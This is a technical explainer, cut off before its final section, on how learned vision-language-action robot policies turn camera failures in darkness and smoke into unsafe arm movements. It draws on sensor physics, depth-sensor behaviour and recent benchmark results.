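# Safety of learned robot policies in darkness and smoke: how failures of perception become failures of movement

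## How learned manipulation policies see and move

A learned manipulation policy is a neural network that controls a robot arm. It takes in camera images, an instruction in words and measurements of the arm's joints, and outputs movements, which it learns from recorded examples. Most of these policies rely on ordinary colour cameras to find the objects they handle. In darkness or smoke, these cameras record little of the scene, but the network still outputs movements, so the arm may move to the wrong place or hit an obstacle or a person.

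Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Night VLA*, gave a seven-jointed Franka research arm the instruction "Pick the hot water bottle". The table held two identical-looking bottles, one with water at about 60 °C and the other at about 20 °C. An RGB-only policy, which sees the scene only through ordinary colour cameras, completed the task in 32% of 50 trials in normal light. It failed so often partly because a colour image does not show which water is hot. When the researchers darkened the camera images in software to imitate night, success fell to 0%. Confusion between the bottles does not easily explain this result, because an arm that still reached a bottle and guessed which one was hot would be right about half the time. The policy probably could no longer guide the gripper to either bottle.

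### Once round the control loop

The same arm illustrates how a picture becomes a movement. A camera at the side of the table takes a frame, and software shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels. A vision encoder, a network of about 400 million parameters, turns the frame into tokens. A token is one slot in a language model's input, which can hold a fragment of a word or an image patch that the encoder has converted into a list of numbers. A small connecting network maps the image tokens into the same numerical space as the instruction's tokens. A language model of 1.7 billion parameters then processes them together, so the words "water bottle" and the pixels of a bottle can jointly affect what comes next.

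The next part of the policy, the action head, produces movements. In the policy that Yu and colleagues used, it outputs seven numbers. Six specify a change in the pose of the end effector (the gripper or tool at the end of the arm), with three for the distance it should travel along each axis and three for its rotation. The seventh controls whether the gripper opens or closes.

No motor moves the gripper through space directly, so a solver has to translate the change of pose into turns of the seven joints. Let *q* stand for the present joint angles, *u* for the requested change of pose and Δ*q* for the joint displacement. A matrix *J*(*q*), the Jacobian, gives the effect of a small turn of each joint on the gripper. Yu and colleagues choose the Δ*q* that minimises

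‖*J*(*q*)Δ*q* − *u*‖² + λ‖Δ*q*‖².

The first term keeps the real motion close to the requested one. The second discourages large joint movements and keeps the calculation stable in awkward postures. The same solver can include a safety filter, which blocks movements that would break a stated limit. The motors then turn, the camera takes another frame, and the loop starts again.

Darkness affects this loop only through the camera. Every later stage performs the same arithmetic on a black frame as on a good one. Yu and colleagues relied on this where a version of their policy lacked a thermal or depth camera. They fed it an image of zeros in that camera's place, so that the number and order of tokens stayed the same. The solver also converts a mistaken change of pose into joint angles as accurately as a correct one.

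Darkness does not affect proprioception, the measurement of the arm's posture by sensors in its joints. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that receives the vector of joint angles along with two or three camera images and the instruction. Without light, such a policy still has an exact record of where the gripper is, which is enough to reach smoothly. It has no measurement of where the bottle is, so it cannot aim the reach well.

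### What the policy learns from demonstrations

Most manipulation policies learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through the task many times while a computer records the sensor readings and the arm's movements. Yu and colleagues collected 600 demonstrations for their three experimental tasks, each with about 200 pairs of observation and movement. The operator moved one arm by hand, and a second arm copied it. Training then adjusts the network until it assigns a high probability to the operator's movement given the matching observation.

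Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, write the objective as maximising the average of

log π(*a* | *o*, *C*),

where π is the policy, *a* the coming movements, *o* the recent camera images and joint angles, and *C* the instruction with any further context. The average runs over the recorded data. It therefore puts no direct requirement on what the policy does with an observation that resembles nothing in the data, which is what researchers mean by out of distribution. The network extrapolates, and the extrapolation may be good or bad.

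Learned policies often generalise well beyond their training data. Ai and colleagues report that their model folded T-shirts on a robot for which the training data held no laundry folding. But in one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, the demonstrations contained essentially no backward motion, and the policy still sometimes proposed moving backwards, towards a wall. It did so more often when the colour image was dark. Black and colleagues also point out that clean demonstrations rarely contain mistakes and so teach little about correcting them. They trained first on more than 10,000 hours of varied robot data, and only then on selected, high-quality examples.

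A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy that starts from a pretrained vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. Google coined the term for its model RT-2 in July 2023, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. In one trial, the researchers told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, whose photograph lay on the counter. It did so although she appeared nowhere in the robot data, because the model had learned to connect her name with her picture during pretraining on the web. Pretraining provides a great deal of information about what things are and look like, but the position of a particular bottle on a table has to come from the sensors.

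### Action heads that sample, and action chunks

A demonstrator often has more than one good way to do a task. In "Touch the box", another task from Yu and colleagues, the operator touched either of two boxes with equal probability. To touch the far box, the operator moved 20 cm forward, and to touch the near box, 20 cm down. A network that learned the average of these movements would go 10 cm forward and 10 cm down and touch neither box.

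Many current action heads avoid this by sampling. They start from random numbers and reshape them, step by step, into one of the movements that the demonstrations make likely. Diffusion models do so by removing noise in stages. Flow matching, a variant of diffusion, trains the network to output a velocity *v* that carries the random numbers towards a demonstrated movement. With *A* for the unfinished movement, *o* for the observation and δ for the step size, each step in Black and colleagues is

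*A*(τ + δ) = *A*(τ) + δ · *v*(*A*(τ), *o*).

They use ten steps of 0.1, so that τ runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, a finished movement. The observation is used only as an input to *v*. The procedure does not check whether the observation contains a bottle, and it always produces a movement after ten steps. That movement can be close to zero if the training data make standing still likely under such an observation, but the sampler has no separate way to return no answer. A hallucinated action is a movement towards a target or a free space that the sensor data do not support.

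Policies usually predict an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the arm carries out before the policy predicts again. Black and colleagues use chunks of 50 movements, and their policy controls the arm at up to 50 movements a second, so a full chunk at that rate lasts one second. If the lights fail just after a prediction, the arm can finish the chunk using the last good image. Ai and colleagues note that robots often execute only the first part of a chunk, which shortens the time between predictions.

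How much an old image matters depends on the task. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark that interferes with policies' camera images during a task, includes a test on a real Franka arm in which one of two cameras lagged by a single round of prediction. It reports that π0.5, a widely used VLA, fell from 100% to 20% success at picking up and placing an object, but still succeeded every time at moving an object across the table. Each figure is based on ten trials.

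### Which models are current

Google DeepMind introduced its newest model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026 as its most capable VLA (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). The Chinese news outlet IT之家 reports in *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型* that the model is open to Google's robotics partners, and that a humanoid robot sorted car parts with a 96% success rate in a trial at Mercedes plants. The start-up Physical Intelligence described π0.7, a model of about five billion parameters, in April 2026, and has offered its latest models through an online service since October (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Other recent VLAs include Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7, MolmoAct2 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

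Outside researchers often work with older, downloadable models. π0.5 dates from 2025, and Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* notes that it is no longer its maker's most advanced model. The night-time bottle experiment used GR00T-N1.5. Failure rates from these models may not apply to the newest ones, although the newer models that their makers describe in detail still use the same basic loop.

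### From a failure of perception to a failure of movement

A perceptual failure occurs when the sensor data, or the policy's internal representation of them, no longer show where things are. A spatial failure is a movement that is wrong in space. Either failure can occur without the other.

*LIBERO-VPro* tested how π0.5 performs when part of its view is missing. On the real arm, replacing the outside camera's view with a black frame while the wrist camera still worked cut success from 100% to 0% at picking and placing, and from 100% to 10% at moving an object. In simulation, covering part or all of the target object in the images lowered success only from 97.2% to 93.4%, presumably because the object was where the demonstrations had led the policy to go anyway. A policy can thus reach the right place without seeing the target, as long as nobody has moved it.

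Spatial failures fall into four kinds, and the harm they do depends on what occupies the space as well as on the movement.

| Spatial failure | Fails only the task when | Can injure or damage when |
|---|---|---|
| Missed grasp | the gripper closes on air | the fingers crush the object or knock it over |
| Reach to an empty or false target | the place is free | a hand or a fragile object is there |
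| Collision | the contact is light and shifts nothing | the force exceeds what a person, an object or the arm can bear |
| Leaving the permitted workspace | the space beyond is clear | people or equipment are in it |

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets numerical limits for the right-hand column in simulated robots. It flags a contact force above 200 newtons, a shift of more than 5 mm in an object not involved in the task, a tilt of more than 15° in a carried object, and a downward slip of 2 cm in the grip. It also flags excessive joint torque and any contact of the arm with itself. The limits are deliberately rough proxies for damage. None covers nearness to people, because the simulated scenes contain no people.

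### Why success rate is a poor measure of safety

The 0% for the bottle in the dark does not distinguish between different failures. The arm may have hovered, closed on air or swept both bottles off the table. Yu and colleagues found this ambiguity in their own results. When the arm came too close to a boundary, the trial could count as a failure whether the safety filter stopped the arm or the arm physically collided with something.

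*SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of manipulation, records task completion and safety violations as separate binary values for each trial. *S* is 1 if the robot completed the task, and *V* is 1 if it broke the safety condition. A robot that freezes and a robot that drives into a wall both have *S* = 0, but *V* is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Both score zero on the success rate, which averages *S*, and on the main measure in *SafeStage*, the rate of safe success, which averages *S*(1 − *V*). Only the violation rate, the average of *V*, differs between them, but a policy can keep it low by hardly moving or by failing before it gets to the dangerous part. Few trials succeed in the dark, so the informative measure there is the share of failures that involve a violation.

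Failures are often unsafe even when the images are intact. Fan and colleagues found safety violations in 58% of failed attempts and 22% of successful ones across 18,000 simulated episodes. Weaker policies also seem to be less safe. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another simulated benchmark, reports unsafe-failure rates of 15% to 37%, and its weaker policies had a larger share of unsafe behaviour in both their successes and their failures.

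A high success rate can also hide safety violations. Fifteen policies that Fan and colleagues tested on LIBERO, a standard set of tabletop tasks, succeeded more than 90% of the time but broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of episodes. On a set of kitchen tasks, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of nine policies, 81.9%, but ranked sixth for safety. Some of these violations result from the tasks and the safety thresholds. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every policy broke a rule in every successful episode, which may mean that the rule is too strict for that task. However, violations also occurred outside simulation, in a small test on a real arm where 4 of 26 successful episodes were unsafe.

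Google now reports safe completion separately for Gemini Robotics 2.5. According to IT之家, a mechanism that steers the robot away from physical hazards raised the rate of safe task completion by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. Without the starting rates, a buyer cannot tell how often the robot still hits something.

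## What darkness and smoke do to cameras and depth sensors

A camera measures light by counting photons, the particles of light. In darkness, few photons reach each pixel, so the image is grainy and nearly black. Smoke blocks photons coming from the object and scatters light from elsewhere into the lens, which usually makes the image pale and low in contrast. Many depth sensors that work well in darkness fail in smoke.

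### Too few photons

Photons arrive at random. If a pixel detects *N* photons on average, the count varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of √*N*, even when nothing in the scene changes. The signal-to-noise ratio divides the signal by this variation:

*N* / √*N* = √*N*.

Lux measures the light falling on a surface. An office desk usually gets several hundred lux, and a dim room a few tens. If a pixel detects 10,000 photons at 200 lux, its signal-to-noise ratio is 100. At 20 lux, the same pixel detects only 1,000 photons, and the ratio falls by a factor of √10, to about 32.

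The loss is steeper in very weak light because the camera's electronics add noise every time they read a pixel. The ratio becomes *N* / √(*N* + *r*²), where *r* is the read noise. If *r* is 5, a pixel that detects 10 photons has a ratio of 1.7, and a pixel that detects one photon has a ratio of 0.2.

Gain multiplies the pixel's signal before the camera turns it into a number. It multiplies the photon noise by the same factor, so the image becomes brighter but no more reliable. Some gain is still useful, because an ordinary image has only 256 levels per colour, and without gain faint differences round to zero. Black clipping is underexposure so severe that the pixels record almost nothing. Software cannot undo it, because many different scenes produce the same black frame.

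*E-VLA* (Zhai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how images from a camera on a small robot arm's wrist darkened as the light dropped. The camera had a fixed gain and exposed each frame for 10 ms. At 200 lux the average pixel value was about 60 out of 255. Below 75 lux most pixels were under 20 and the objects were barely visible, and below 20 lux the frames were completely black. A person can easily find a bottle on a table at 20 lux, so a robot's camera can fail in a room where people see well. These thresholds apply to one camera with unusually low gain, and a more sensitive camera would keep working in weaker light.

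Shrinking the image before it enters the policy reduces the noise somewhat. If software averages a frame of 1280 by 960 pixels down to 224 by 224, about 24 original pixels contribute to each new one, and the signal-to-noise ratio rises roughly fivefold. Averaging can't recover detail in areas where the pixels were clipped to zero, because the result is still zero.

Simulated darkness can miss much of this. Dividing every pixel of a well-lit image by ten also divides the noise by ten, so the darkened image keeps the original signal-to-noise ratio until rounding destroys the detail. *DepthDark* (Zeng, 2025) adds simulated noise and lens flare to the artificial night images it uses to train a depth network.

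### Exposure time and blur

A longer exposure collects more photons. At 20 lux, exposing for 100 ms instead of 10 ms restores the photon count of 200 lux. But a camera on a moving arm travels during the exposure. At a speed of 0.2 m/s, it covers

0.2 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.02 m,

or 2 cm, compared with 2 mm in 10 ms.

The resulting blur depends on the object's distance. For a camera moving sideways at speed *v* during an exposure *T*, an object at distance *Z* smears over *f* · *v* · *T* / *Z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. A camera with a 60° field of view and an image 224 pixels wide has an *f* of about 194. The 2 cm of travel then smears an object 30 cm away over 13 pixels, and an object 1.5 m away over fewer than 3. *RealX3D* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) notes that such depth-dependent blur also makes it harder to match points between views. A wrist camera is most prone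 to blur because it moves with the arm and works close to objects. A fixed camera keeps the table sharp but still blurs the moving gripper.

Long exposures also delay the image. A camera that exposes for 100 ms can deliver at most ten frames a second, and each finished frame contains light that is up to a tenth of a second old.

Zhai and colleagues tested how blur affects a small VLA whose only camera was on the robot's wrist. They changed the light and the exposure time together and did not train the policy on blurred images. The table gives the scores for putting an object into a cup and for sorting objects by colour, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

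| Exposure time | Pick and place | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 100% | 77.5% |
| 200 ms | 85% | 75% |
| 300 ms | 40% | 52.5% |
| 500 ms | 15% | 20% |
| 1000 ms | 0% | 5% |

With the usual 10 ms exposure, the same type of policy scored 0% at picking and placing in 20 lux. A 100 ms exposure would have collected ten times as much light, and the policy evidently tolerated that much blur, so part of its failure at 20 lux may come from the fixed camera settings. At 2 lux, though, the camera would need a full second to collect as much light as it does in 10 ms at 200 lux, and the arm never completed the task with one-second exposures. The arm also paused between action chunks while the policy computed, which may have kept some frames sharper than the exposure time suggests. An arm that moves continuously might not tolerate exposures as long.

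### How smoke changes an image

Smoke and haze weaken the light from an object and add scattered light along the line of sight, as Liu and colleagues describe. The standard model combines the two effects:

*I* = *J* · *t* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−β*d*).

Here *I* is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, and *J* is the brightness it would record in clear air. The transmission *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The airlight *A* is the brightness of smoke so thick that nothing behind it is visible. *d* is the distance from the camera to the object in metres, and the extinction coefficient β measures how strongly each metre of smoke weakens the light.

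For β = 1 per metre, 61% of an object's light reaches the camera from 0.5 m away, but only 5% from 3 m. Suppose a bottle has a brightness of 200 in clear air, the table behind it 50, and the smoke 180. At 0.5 m the camera records about 192 for the bottle and 101 for the table, which leaves a clear edge. At 3 m it records about 181 and 174. The difference has shrunk from 150 grey levels in clear air to about 7, and noise can easily hide it.

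The smoky image in this example is bright, so a check for underexposure would not flag it. A longer exposure would brighten the smoke and the bottle in the same proportion and soon saturate the pixels.

A wrist camera half a metre from the bottle may therefore still show it when a camera across the room does not. But one clear camera may not be enough for a policy that has learned to use two. In *LIBERO-VPro*, π0.5 could not pick and place an object with its wrist camera alone.

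The model above assumes that the smoke is equally dense and bright everywhere. Where the density varies, the product β*d* becomes the sum of the densities along the line of sight. A thick wisp can then hide the gripper while the table remains visible, and a moment later hide the table instead. *SmokeSeer* (2025) lists the unpredictable movement of smoke in the wind as one of the difficulties of filming with a fire department's drone. It gives no error figures for this footage because the true appearance of the scene was too hard to obtain.

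Researchers can control conditions more closely indoors. *SmokeBench* (2025) describes 43 indoor scenes in which a fixed camera recorded the room first clear and then as a generator filled it with smoke. The dataset includes one frame every two seconds to capture the changing smoke concentration. Liu and colleagues instead moved a camera along a rail, so it could repeat the same path in good and bad conditions, and measured the shape of each scene with a laser scanner.

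A lamp on the robot helps in darkness but can degrade the image in smoke. It lights the smoke directly in front of the lens most strongly, which raises the airlight. Its light also crosses the smoke twice, to the object and back, so the surviving share is exp(−2β*d*). For β = 1 per metre, this is 37% at 0.5 m and 0.25% at 3 m, before counting the normal spread of the beam. Mounting the lamp away from the camera reduces the glare, because less of the brightly lit smoke is then in front of the lens.

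The type of smoke also affects what a camera records. Theatrical fog consists of droplets that mostly scatter light, which makes it look white. Soot from a fire absorbs much of the light and can darken the whole room, so the camera receives few photons and the image has low contrast. Experiments that use fog machines do not fully reproduce these conditions.

### How depth sensors measure distance

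Many robots carry a depth sensor because a single image does not directly give distances. Passive stereo compares the images of two ordinary cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. This shift is the disparity, and Gregorek, Dethlefsen and colleagues (2026), in *ShotcreteDepth*, give the standard conversion:

depth = baseline × focal length / disparity.

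With a baseline (the distance between the cameras) of 5 cm and a focal length of 600 pixels, an object shifts between the two images by 60 pixels at 0.5 m and by 10 pixels at 3 m. A matching error of one pixel therefore changes the estimated depth by about 8 mm at 0.5 m and about 30 cm at 3 m. The software needs visible texture to match points, but noise hides texture in darkness and scattered light washes it out in smoke.

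Active infrared stereo adds a projector that casts an invisible pattern of dots onto the scene. The dots give the cameras something to match even on a blank wall in complete darkness. Structured light, a related method, compares a known projected pattern with its image in a single camera.

A time-of-flight camera sends out modulated infrared light and measures how long the light takes to return, as the review *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (2025) explains. Lidar uses the same principle with laser light, usually in short pulses that sweep across the scene. The distance to an object is *c*Δ*t*/2, where Δ*t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light. Light returns from an object one metre away after about 6.7 billionths of a second.

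Active sensors supply their own light, so they do not need a lit room. In *A New Wave in Robotics*, Harlow, Jang and colleagues (2023) rate depth cameras and lidar as fully capable in darkness but "occluded" in smoke, dust and fog. They rate ordinary cameras as limited in all these conditions, and radar, which uses much longer waves, as fully capable in all of them.

| Depth sensor | In darkness | In smoke | Typical error in smoke |
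|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stereo | Degrades as noise hides texture | Degrades as contrast fades | Gaps and wrong matches |
| Active infrared stereo | Works | Smoke weakens the dots and scatters their light | Gaps and wrong matches |
| Time-of-flight camera | Works | Light from the smoke mixes with light from the object | Distances that are too short |
| Lidar | Works | Smoke blocks some pulses and reflects others | Missing points and points in mid-air |

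### Missing returns and false ones

A missing return occurs when too little light comes back from an object for the sensor to detect. A false return occurs when smoke reflects enough light to look like a surface. Lidar can then report a solid-looking cloud of points where there is only smoke. A time-of-flight camera can also report a distance at which there is neither smoke nor an object. If equally strong light comes back from smoke at 0.5 m and a bottle at 2 m, the simplest kind of time-of-flight camera combines the two signals and reports 1.25 m.

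In *See Through Smoke*, Lu, Rosa and colleagues (2020) compared milliMap, their radar mapping system for emergency crews, with other sensors. They drove a small robot carrying a lidar, a depth camera, a colour camera and a radar through a 12 by 1.5 m corridor filled with machine-made smoke at three densities. Even in the lightest smoke, the lidar map showed false objects and missed real ones. The depth and colour cameras also failed, while the radar system reproduced the corridor at all three densities. The researchers present these results as maps and give no error figures for smoke, so the test does not show how large each sensor's errors were.

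More recent tests, also from navigation rather than manipulation, gave similar results. Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments*, drove a wheeled robot along the same tunnel route in no fog, light fog and dense fog. Mapping and position estimates from lidar worsened as the fog thickened, while the radar continued to work. In *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (2026), dense smoke over a 20 by 20 m area severely degraded a lidar but did not affect radar.

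*AF-RLIO* (2025) used smoke generators outdoors to test how smoke affects a robot's estimate of its own position. The smoke shortened the lidar's range and hid large parts of its view, and measurements were poor even where the smoke only partly blocked the beam. A positioning method that relied on lidar and motion sensors failed as soon as the robot entered the smoke, while methods that included radar kept track of the robot. Of the four methods compared, the worst had a position error of 12.8 m, and the others had errors between 0.55 and 0.67 m. The lidar recovered gradually as the smoke cleared.

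Good error figures for smoke are scarce, partly because smoke also disables the instruments normally used to measure the true values. Mukherjee and colleagues had to rely on a route they had marked out with a measuring tape before the experiment, and their detailed error statistics cover only clear air.

Gregorek and colleagues recorded sensor data in the dust of a sealed, artificially lit construction site where workers sprayed concrete onto surfaces. The dust sometimes blinded the lidar partly or completely, and at other times made its measurements noisy. It also appeared in the lidar data as clouds that the camera and the human eye could mostly see through. The researchers had to mark these points by hand before they could use the lidar as a reference. A different lidar, with a wavelength of 1550 nm instead of 903 nm, returned no depth at all in the dust. The researchers suggest that either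 the longer wavelength or the device's internal processing could explain this.

Lidar therefore does not always outperform a camera in bad air. At this site, dust affected the lidar more than it did the stereo camera. The survey *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) also finds that fog and smoke affect lidar most, because they weaken its beam and strongly reflect it back.

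The effect on a robot depends on how its software interprets the sensor data. A map can mark each region as free, occupied or unknown. If the software treats a missing return as free space, the arm may move into an obstacle that the sensor did not register. If it marks the region as unknown, the robot can stop or look from another side. A false return can block a safe path or give the gripper a target that is not there.

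Lu and colleagues consider false obstacles generally more harmful than false free space when mapping a building. A false wall can make a whole wing seem unreachable, while a robot or firefighter can usually avoid an unexpected obstacle on reaching it. This reasoning holds only if the obstacle can still be detected at close range. An arm whose only depth sensor fails in smoke cannot detect it even then, so false free space is probably the more dangerous error for that arm.

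Some experiments reproduce the missing lidar returns that smoke causes, but not the false ones. The 4D radar survey describes a study that simulated smoke by deleting lidar scans. A system could pass that test and still stop for a cloud of smoke or reach towards it.

### Depth that a network estimates from images

Neural networks can fill the gaps that conventional stereo leaves. In the construction data of Gregorek and colleagues, the stereo camera's built-in software gave a depth for 61% of the image, while three neural networks using the same pair of images covered all of it. The networks were also more accurate, with average errors of 0.31 to 0.34 m compared with 1.47 m. But because the networks' depth maps have no gaps, they don't show where the evidence was weak. The comparison also uses only points where the lidar had a valid measurement, so it omits places where dust blinded the lidar,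 which may well be among the hardest.

Other networks estimate depth from a single colour image. A small object nearby and a large object farther away can produce the same image, so the network chooses between them using regularities from its training data, such as the usual sizes of things and the way floors recede. It outputs a distance for every pixel, even where darkness or smoke has hidden the scene, so the depth map can look smooth and plausible but be wrong.

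Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDepth*, call errors of this kind structural hallucinations. They trained two depth networks on the same 59,000 images, one starting from a model that generates pictures from text and the other from a model that edits existing pictures. When they degraded the input images, the network built on the text-to-image model produced severe structural errors, while the one built on the editing model preserved the scene's shape better. They attribute this difference to the original training, in which a text-to-image model learns to produce convincing content and an editing model learns to change a picture's style without disturbing its layout.

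The full method also trains the network to represent clean and degraded versions of the same scene in the same way. This can reduce the effect of moderate haze, but no network trained this way can reliably detect an object that has left no trace in the pixels.

Zeng reports that large, general-purpose depth networks also become notably less effective in low light, and attributes this largely to a shortage of dark training images with correct depths. Zeng's own network does better on night-time driving data, but that does not show how well it would measure depth on a table within a robot arm's reach. Standard benchmarks are of limited help here because most measure accuracy and not robustness, as *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (Nugent, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper's alternative generates artificial scenes and varies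 the lighting, materials, objects and camera one at a time.

The construction site provides figures from a real place with dust and poor light. Gregorek and colleagues tested three single-image networks there:

| Network | Average error | Average relative error | Points within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything v3, aligned | 0.55 m | 13% | 83% |
| MoGe-2, aligned | 0.58 m | 14% | 82% |
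| Marigold-E2E, aligned | 0.72 m | 17% | 73% |
| MoGe-2 alone | 0.83 m | 21% | 59% |

"Aligned" means the researchers corrected the overall scale and offset of the estimate using 500 depth points from a stereo camera. A robot with only one camera would not have these points, so the last row is closest to its situation. The test has no matching figures for clean air and good light, so it is unclear how much of the error the dust and darkness caused. If the relative error of 21% also held at half a metre, the error would be about 10 cm, more than the width of most bottles.

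## How missing visual evidence becomes a wrong movement

When darkness or smoke hides an object from a robot's cameras, the vision encoder's output no longer shows where the object is, but the action head still produces a movement. That movement tends to follow the learned spatial prior, which reflects where objects usually were and how the arm usually moved in the demonstrations. The arm then carries out the action chunk without correction. By the end, it may be in a position that no demonstration contained, where the policy's next movements are even less reliable.

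Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup. In 70% of its demonstrations the cup stood 10 cm to the left of the table's centre, and in the other 30% it stood 10 cm to the right. The lights go out before the arm moves.

### The encoder loses the object's position

Let *z* stand for the encoder's output, known as features. The rest of the policy has no other access to the scene. It computes the probability of a movement *a* as

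π(*a* | *z*, *q*, *C*),

where *q* stands for the joint angles and *C* for the instruction. A cup on the left and a cup on the right both give a black frame, so *z* is the same in both cases, and so are the probabilities. A larger language model or a better action head cannot change this.

Encoders can also lose position information in good light. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested policies on delicate tasks with a framework called MetaFine. In a simulated task of putting a peg in a hole, π0.5 grasped the peg in 39% of trials and never aligned it with the hole. The researchers replaced its vision encoder with one that combines detail at several scales, and left the language model and action head unchanged. Grasping rose to 67% and alignment to 32%. The later stages could evidently already align the peg, but the original encoder did not give them its position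 accurately enough.

Changes in lighting can cause a similar loss. On a task that required grasping a particular part of an object, the success rate of the best policy that Xu and colleagues tested fell from 80% to 15% under the most severe lighting change. On another task, two policies had success rates of 85% and 79% in normal light, but under the same lighting change one succeeded 83% of the time and the other 11%. A good success rate in normal light is therefore a poor predictor of how well a policy will perform when the light changes.

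Camera placement is one reason for such differences. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the brightness, direction and colour of the light and the pattern of shadows in the simulated LIBERO tasks. A separate test added noise and blur to the images. The table gives success rates for some of the policies tested.

| Policy | Wrist camera | Normal | Changed light | Noise and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
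| OpenVLA | No | 76.5% | 4.4% | 19.3% |
| Nora | No | 87.9% | 31.0% | 17.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, outside camera only | No | 95.3% | 68.2% | 51.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 97.1% | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| π0 | Yes | 94.2% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, where adding a wrist camera reduced the performance loss under changed light from 27 points to 11. Fei and colleagues suggest that the light mainly altered the outside view, while the close view from the wrist stayed fairly stable. They checked this by replacing images with black frames. Three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials when only the outside view was black, but success fell almost to zero when every view was black. The partial protection a wrist camera gives in a badly lit room therefore does not extend to a dark one.

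Newer policies score higher on the same tests. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 98.3% success under changed light and 84.0% with noise, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 94.9% and 90.2% for a model called ABot-M0. These improvements are real, but a policy that can learn to ignore an odd shadow when the object is visible still cannot learn to find an object that has left no trace in the image.

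Long exposures in weak light cause blur, which remains a serious problem for learned policies. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven policies under 22 kinds of disturbance. π0.5 kept 77% of its normal success rate when the brightness changed, but only 34% under motion blur and 0.5% at the strongest blur. TBD-VLA stayed near 68% at all three strengths of blur, so not all VLAs share this weakness.

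### The action head still outputs a movement

The action head outputs seven numbers, and no combination of them can indicate that the cup is not visible. Seven zeros would keep the arm still, but the demonstrators worked in the light, so training did not teach the policy to output zeros when the images are black.

Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, give a useful way to count what is missing. They consider a planner that may decline to answer. Its results fall into three groups whose probabilities add up to one:

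*S* + *H* + *A* = 1.

*S* is the probability that the planner outputs a valid plan, *H* that it outputs an invalid one, and *A* that it outputs none. An ordinary policy cannot decline to output a plan, so *A* is zero and any decrease in *S* increases *H* by the same amount.

To decline sensibly, the planner needs a checker that rejects bad plans. Soh and Lim show that if the checker accepts a bad plan with probability ε and the planner may try *q* plans, *H* is at most *q*ε. With an error rate of 2% and ten attempts, the limit is 20%. But a checker that uses the same black images as the policy has no better evidence about the cup, so its error rate would probably rise in the dark.

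### Where the arm goes without evidence

Without an image of the cup, the best that training can provide is the distribution of positions in the demonstrations. What the arm does with it depends on how the action head learned. Measure positions in centimetres from the centre, with left as negative. A network trained to minimise the squared error would reach to the average,

0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 10 = −4,

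which is 4 cm left of the centre. No cup ever stood there. The nearer of the two possible cups is 6 cm away.

An action head that samples avoids this average. It reaches all the way to the left in 70% of trials and all the way to the right in 30%. If the cup's real position follows the same proportions, the arm goes to the wrong side with a probability of

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Some action heads, such as OpenVLA-OFT's, minimise the absolute error instead of the squared error. The best prediction is then the median of the demonstrated actions, so if most demonstrations go left, the arm always goes left.

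| Action head | Reach in the dark | Trials without a cup there |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises squared error | 4 cm left | 100% |
| Samples | 10 cm left or 10 cm right | 42% |
| Minimises absolute error | 10 cm left | 30% |

Sampling is worse here than always choosing the more common side, although it is usually better in good light. The last two figures assume that the cup is still on each side as often as before. If someone now always puts it on the right, the policy that samples goes the wrong way in 70% of trials, and the policy that always goes left is wrong every time.

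A dim image does not remove the pull towards the usual place. Suppose the few remaining pixels are twice as likely to look as they do if the cup is on the right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is on the right is

(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.46.

The image is evidence that the cup is on the right, but the left is still more probable, so even a policy that weighed the evidence perfectly would go left more often than right. That is reasonable if the only aim is to find the cup, but it endangers anyone who has put a hand where the cup used to be.

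A sampler will sometimes also reach between the two places. Soh and Lim prove this for policies whose output changes smoothly with the random numbers they start from. For example, the starting point might be a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution. Numbers below about 0.52 lead to the left and higher ones to the right, which gives the 70:30 split. Because the output changes smoothly, numbers close to 0.52 lead somewhere in the middle. A gripper that can catch a cup from up to 3 cm off misses both cups when it lands between 7 cm left and 7 cm right of centre. If raising the number by 0.01 moves the reach by at most 1 cm, at least about 5% of reaches land in this gap.

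The proof concerns cases where the movements in between are physically forbidden, for instance because a vase stands between the cups. It also assumes that the policy has perfect information about the scene. Neither more light nor more data would remove this error. Choosing a side before sampling the details of the movement could remove it, because the choice no longer has to change smoothly.

### Evidence that policies memorise places

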